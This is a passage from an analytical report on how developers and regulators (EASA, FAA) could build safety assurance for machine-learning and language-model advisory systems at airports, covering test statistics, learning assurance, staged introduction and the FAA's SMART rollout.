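Testing alone is unlikely to show that a system meets the stricter limits. A developer needs about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure to show with 95% confidence that failures happen less than once in 10,000 hours. For a limit of one failure in a million hours, the developer needs about three million. The developer therefore has to rely partly on the design, for example by having separate, simpler software check every runway named in a message against the aircraft's track.

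### The "only advisory" argument

A developer could argue that all these failures are minor because the pilot remains responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft, and so is no worse off after a failure than in an aircraft that never had the system. This is a good argument when the system stops and the pilot knows it. The FAA is also willing to consider traffic advisory systems under the easier process, which suggests that it does not regard every failure of traffic advice as serious.

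But legal responsibility is separate from the severity of a failure, because a pilot can be legally responsible for a collision that a wrong message helped cause. The safety evaluation has to consider how a failure affects the pilot's ability to cope. The false engine-fire warnings and the UK helicopter flight described earlier are good evidence that automated information changes what pilots do.

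The argument also conflicts with the developer's case for the system, because an advisory prevents collisions only if pilots act on it. A developer who claims that an alert makes pilots search several times as effectively cannot also assume that a false alert has no effect on where they look, since pilots often have no way to tell a false alert from a real one.

It also leaves out everyone else near the airport, such as the pilot of an undetected Piper Cub, who never agreed to the added risk. One wrong broadcast from a ground station can mislead every pilot on the frequency at once.

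A "minor" classification is therefore easiest to defend for a system that gives ADS-B positions, makes it obvious when it has stopped working and does not lead pilots to look out less. Evidence that pilots still look out as much would have to come from a test like the one with an unreported aircraft. The warning about two aircraft on final might also qualify if it gives their positions and leaves the response to the pilots. Adding "go around" to that warning would make it much harder to call the worst failure minor, because a pilot who climbs away on bad advice could hit an aircraft overhead.

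## Assembling the assurance evidence and monitoring use

Once a developer and a regulator agree on how serious each failure would be, the developer has to show that the software is good enough. Developers of conventional aircraft software usually do this by following DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept. The standard suits code that people write, but following it is not enough to justify a model that learned its task from data.

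### Why tracing the code is not enough

Under DO-178C, a developer breaks each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write code for them, and records which code meets which requirement. Testers check the software against the requirements and, for more critical software, measure how much of the code their tests have run. Suppose the system must announce any aircraft on final that will reach the runway within 60 seconds. A line of code divides distance by speed and compares the result with 60. A reviewer can find and check that line, and can question any line that no requirement explains.

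A model that infers a pilot's intention from a radio call has no such line. The language model in the Georgia Tech system contains about 27 billion learned numbers, and none of them means "landing on Runway 17". Measuring coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a neural network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. One radio call would therefore cover the whole model but reveal almost nothing about how it handles the next one.

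DO-178C is still useful for showing that the computer carries out the model's arithmetic correctly, but evidence that the arithmetic leads to the right answer has to come from the data, the training and the tests. EASA calls the work of producing this evidence learning assurance. The developer has to show that it found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on inputs that were not used in training.

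### The file, item by item

Suppose a developer has the FCC's permission to run a station at Strawn that announces traffic positions without waiting for a request. The station also announces a pilot's intention when the pilot's radio call matches the aircraft's track.

The file starts with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For Strawn, these might be one runway, left-hand patterns, at most ten aircraft at once and a working ADS-B receiver. The domain should also include aircraft without ADS-B Out, because the airport cannot keep them away and the system cannot detect when one arrives, so the design has to cope with them. Otherwise, a developer could assume that every aircraft has ADS-B Out and treat any Piper Cub the system missed as outside the domain.

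The data then have to represent that domain. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it will expect traceable data and independence between the training and test sets. Dividing one airport's recordings at random would probably not make the sets independent, since the same student pilots would be in both. Even a large collection can have gaps. Two landing directions, day and night, four kinds of aircraft and three levels of traffic make 48 combinations, and a year of recordings may not include a single jet landing at night in the less-used direction. The developer can collect more data for that case or exclude it from the domain. The system can recognize a jet with ADS-B Out, though not the Cub, so it can stop giving advice when such a jet arrives.

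The developer records the data, software and settings used to train each version of the model. The version installed at the airport may differ from the trained version, for instance because the developer compressed it to fit a small computer. Under EASA's guidance, the developer has to show that such a conversion did not make the model worse. The simplest way is to repeat the tests on the airport's own hardware.

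Evidence of robustness covers new or slightly altered inputs. EASA's guidance includes an objective to put a number on how well the model's performance carries over to new cases. One simple bound, which follows from Hoeffding's inequality, holds with probability 1 − δ for *n* independent test cases:

$$\text{true error}\le\text{test error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The Georgia Tech system got the pilot's intention wrong in 17.2% of 250 test calls. At 95% confidence, the margin for sampling error is 7.7 percentage points, so the test supports an error rate below about 25%. With 10,000 calls, the margin would be 1.2 points. This bound holds only if future calls resemble the test calls, so it would no longer apply if a flying school with many foreign students moved to Strawn. The developer should also test the model with the first half second cut from some calls and with some aircraft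 tracks shifted by 100 feet. If either change switches the model's answer from "Runway 17" to "Runway 35", the model is too fragile to use.

EASA separates explanations for engineers and investigators from explanations for users. Investigators need the recorded audio, tracks, model version and message. A pilot on base has no time for reasons but needs to know where the information came from, as in "Traffic reported three miles south, position not confirmed". The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. Taken literally, this would exclude most large neural networks. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects additional safety measures where full insight is impossible. That seems more workable, provided those measures do not depend on the same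 model.

The human factors evidence should include the test with an unreported aircraft, because having a pilot in charge does not show that the pilot can catch the system's mistakes. EASA (2026) likewise told Asian and Pacific regulators that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The developer's advertising also matters, because selling a station as having "the mind of a pilot", as MicroTower's maker does, encourages pilots to expect the software to fail in the ways a person does. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) rejects the idea of an AI copilot partly because pilots might form that expectation.

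The station can fall back to announcing only positions if it cannot identify a caller, and only the wind if its ADS-B receiver fails. Complete failure is harder to handle because pilots cannot tell a failed station from one with nothing to report. A six-second status message every ten minutes would let them tell the difference and would use 1% of the airtime.

The last item is the plan for updates. EASA's proposal does not allow a safety-related model to keep learning in service. The developer has to train each new version offline and introduce it through a documented process. For new hardware, the developer also has to work out which of the old evidence still applies.

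### Language models from another company

A developer who builds on someone else's language model cannot supply much of this file. The Georgia Tech system used one model from OpenAI and one from Google, and neither company publishes its full training data, so the developer cannot show that the data represent Strawn or exclude the test recordings. The recordings have been public since 2024, and a newer model trained on them might do better in the test than on new calls. Testing with new, private recordings would avoid this problem.

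Freezing the model mainly prevents unwanted updates. A developer can keep a downloaded model such as Google's unchanged for years, but the provider of a hosted model may alter or withdraw it. Even a frozen model can behave differently with a new prompt, as in the Half Moon Bay tests, so the assurance file has to cover the prompt and example calls as part of the software.

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) does not cover these models, and its 2025 proposal also leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

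A language model is probably easiest to justify if it is used only before the station goes on the air. It could label recorded calls, people could check every label, and the developer could train a small model on the checked data. In its paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA accepts that a tool may not need qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. If the language model has to run live, the developer can restrict it to choosing from a fixed list of intentions and have conventional software reject any choice that the aircraft's track contradicts.

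### EASA's levels and proposals

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. The table adds an example of each level near an airport.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information that plays no part in a decision | Counting landings for the airport's records |
| 1A | Assists a person | "Traffic four miles north" |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | "Extend downwind, follow the Cessna" |
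| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Extending downwind through the autopilot while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Flying the whole pattern and landing |

An advisory system is therefore Level 1. A developer should still confirm this for an unattended ground station, because it times its transmissions automatically and may be unsupervised. Level 1 seems the better reading, since the pilots decide what their aircraft do.

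The 2024 guidance is the second issue of EASA's Concept Paper and covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed, but has already applied the concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular product.

Aviation standards grade software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, and EASA will at first exclude machine learning from levels A and B. Software that could cause a hazardous failure, such as announcing the wrong runway, normally has to meet level B, though the FAA accepts lower levels in the lightest airplanes. A station that announces only positions is more likely to stay within EASA's limit.

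The binding rules will come from the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI, which reach aviation through Article 108, an amendment to the EU's basic aviation regulation. In November 2025, EASA's NPA 2025-07 proposed detailed specifications for applying these requirements to aviation, with three months for public comment. EASA plans a second proposal in 2026 to connect the specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation.

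That second step matters most to a developer because the first proposal does not specify which existing rule a ground station or cockpit device must meet. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists the regulations the agency plans to amend, including those on air operations, air traffic services, ground equipment and aerodromes. But EASA's September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators does not mention a second proposal in its list of recent work on AI, so the plan may have been delayed.

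EASA released a draft of the Concept Paper's third issue on June 3, 2026, and comments closed on August 12. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds Level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. These additions matter little to a developer whose Level 1 system learns from labeled recordings.

### The FAA and the joint standard

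The FAA's roadmap is a strategy rather than a set of requirements. The agency plans to use existing safety rules wherever they work, start with low-risk uses and hold the designer responsible for what the AI does. The FAA also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and expects to assure each differently. Version I, published in 2024, still seems to be current as of early December 2026. A research report published in June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

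In the meantime, the FAA decides what evidence each project needs in an "issue paper". The closest precedent is a neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA approved an issue paper for it at level D, the second lowest. Collins supplied the network's design and operational design domain, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA did not relax its requirements even though the network was only one part of a larger program.

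This precedent is encouraging, but a system that interprets radio calls would be harder to justify. The Collins network replaces a slower conventional calculation, so engineers should be able to generate as many correct answers as they need and compare its outputs with them. No formula gives the correct meaning of a radio call such as "Skyhawk, four-mile straight-in", so developers have to rely on human labels, which are expensive and sometimes wrong.

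European and American standards bodies are writing a joint standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first issue to models that learn offline from labeled examples, up to level C. The first issue leaves out human factors, so a developer could meet the whole standard without testing whether pilots stop looking outside. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The target date was then June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives December 31.

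The two regulators also have different concerns about the standard. EASA mainly worries that it will arrive too late for the AI Act rules. The FAA is concerned that it concentrates on how developers build a model, and wants measurements of the finished model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes and how completely the data cover its valid inputs. A developer who keeps full training records and makes these measurements would be better prepared for either regulator.

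| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with obligations taking effect in stages |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal |
| EASA's second proposal | Planned for 2026 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 3 | Draft guidance |
| FAA AI roadmap | Agency strategy, not binding |
| DO-178C | Published standard that both regulators accept |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft standard |

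### 300,000 hours without a failure

None of these documents removes the problem of proving that a failure is rare. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). Setting this to 5% gives

$$\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}.$$

If a system runs for *T* hours without a failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*T*. The limit for a hazardous failure in a light airplane is one in 100,000 flight hours, so the developer needs 300,000 hours without one to support that claim. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 474,000 hours.

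If each takeoff or landing involves six minutes near the runway, an airport with 50,000 takeoffs and landings a year provides 5,000 flight hours annually. One station would need 60 years to collect the required hours, and 24 such stations would need two and a half. Strictly, the count also restarts with each new version of the model.

The separate runway check suggested earlier can reduce the amount of testing. If the model names the wrong runway once in 100 hours and the check misses one in 1,000 of these errors, pilots hear a wrong runway once in 100,000 hours. The developer can support that miss rate by showing that the check catches all of 3,000 realistic wrong-runway messages, which takes a computer very little time. Measuring the model's own error rate might take a few thousand hours.

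This works only if the check and the model fail for different reasons. If the airport's runway data are wrong, both may be wrong. Suppose one wrong-runway message in 20 comes from such a shared cause and gets past the check. Pilots would then hear a wrong runway about once in 2,000 hours, 50 times the limit. The developer should look for shared causes before relying on the multiplication.

Limiting what the station can say also reduces the evidence required. If it never recommends a maneuver, it cannot recommend the wrong one, which is the failure with the strictest limit. If it also never names a runway, the most serious remaining failures are probably major ones, such as giving a wrong position, and the requirement falls to 30,000 hours. The software has to enforce these restrictions, because stating them in the manual would not stop a language model from adding "go around".

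### Introducing the system in stages

A developer can collect some of these hours in service, provided that early failures do little harm. The periods and limits below are examples.

| Stage | What pilots hear | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running, three months | Nothing | No wrong runways in the messages the system would have sent |
| Staffed operation, 200 daytime hours | Traffic positions, with someone ready to switch the system off | Fewer than nine wrong positions, and no clear fall in pilots' own calls |
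| Unattended daytime operation, six months | Positions and confirmed intentions | Acceptable results in the unreported-aircraft test |
| Full stated hours | The same | Monthly checks stay within the limits |

Silent running shows what the system would have announced, but not how pilots would have reacted. The staffed stage is the first chance to observe their reactions. Staff should have a radio as well as a switch, in case they have to divert aircraft as at Manassas.

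The developer should write the stopping rules before the first broadcast, before anyone has a reason to excuse a bad result. The system should be stopped the first time it gives a wrong runway. For wrong positions, suppose two errors per 100 hours is acceptable, which would mean about four on average during the staffed stage. Stopping at the ninth error would then halt a system with the acceptable error rate about 2% of the time, and one with three times that rate about 85% of the time. The person who applies the rules should not be responsible for selling the system.

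Pilots need an easy way to report a bad message, but the developer can't rely on their reports alone because pilots may not know a message was wrong. Each month, staff should also check a random sample of messages and look for aircraft the system missed. A rise in calls the system labels "Unknown" may be the first sign that local traffic or radio habits have changed. After a serious event, the developer should save the recordings before anything overwrites them, notify the airport and the regulator, and keep the system off until someone has found the cause.

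A new version of the model should first run silently beside the old one. Suppose they differ on 150 of 10,000 messages. People need to judge only those 150 to compare them, although errors they share will stay hidden. If the new version is right in 90 cases and the old one in 60, the new one is probably better overall. But if three of its 60 errors are wrong runways that the old version got right, the developer should not install it. The developer also has to repeat the full set of offline tests, because rare dangers may not occur while the two versions run together.

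### The FAA's introduction of SMART

The FAA introduced its own AI advisory tool much faster in 2026. SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), the congestion-prediction software mentioned earlier, recommends changes to routes and schedules, and FAA staff decide whether to pass them on. Air Space Intelligence supplies it under a 12-year, $875 million contract.

The FAA started using SMART around Washington, D.C., on September 21. Lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before national use, according to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). That period would have ended on December 20. On November 10, after 50 days, the agency said SMART was active at all 22 centers that control traffic between airports (Daleo, 2026).

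The FAA said SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of ten minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel. The time saved totals about 30 hours. These figures measure efficiency, not safety, and don't show how often staff rejected a recommendation or whether the changes delayed other flights. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called the tool essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers remain in charge. Don Beyer, one of the early skeptics in Congress, said a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

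Daleo (2026) reported in *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* that the controllers' union said it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART, although major airlines took part. The lawmakers wrote in their October letter that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and that some safety staff had received only days of notice or none. They asked for a pause and for the measurements that would determine whether the evaluation had succeeded. After the national expansion, two dozen House Democrats called SMART "largely untested", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. They also cited a nationwide ground stop on November 13, but a telecommunications fault caused it, so it is not evidence against SMART.

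The critics have a stronger case about the process than about the danger. SMART does not manage aircraft in flight, and a bad recommendation is more likely to cause a delay than a collision. SMART therefore needs less safety evidence than a system that warns a pilot on base, who has seconds to respond. The FAA may also have unpublished test results. But Duffy's assurance is another version of the "only advisory" argument, and it does not show how carefully busy staff check the recommendations.

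The FAA is SMART's customer and user as well as the aviation regulator. A private company with a CTAF station would probably have to satisfy FAA reviewers before its first broadcast. When the FAA expanded SMART beyond the Washington area 40 days before the evaluation was due to end, it also gave up the chance to compare that area with centers that did not have the system.
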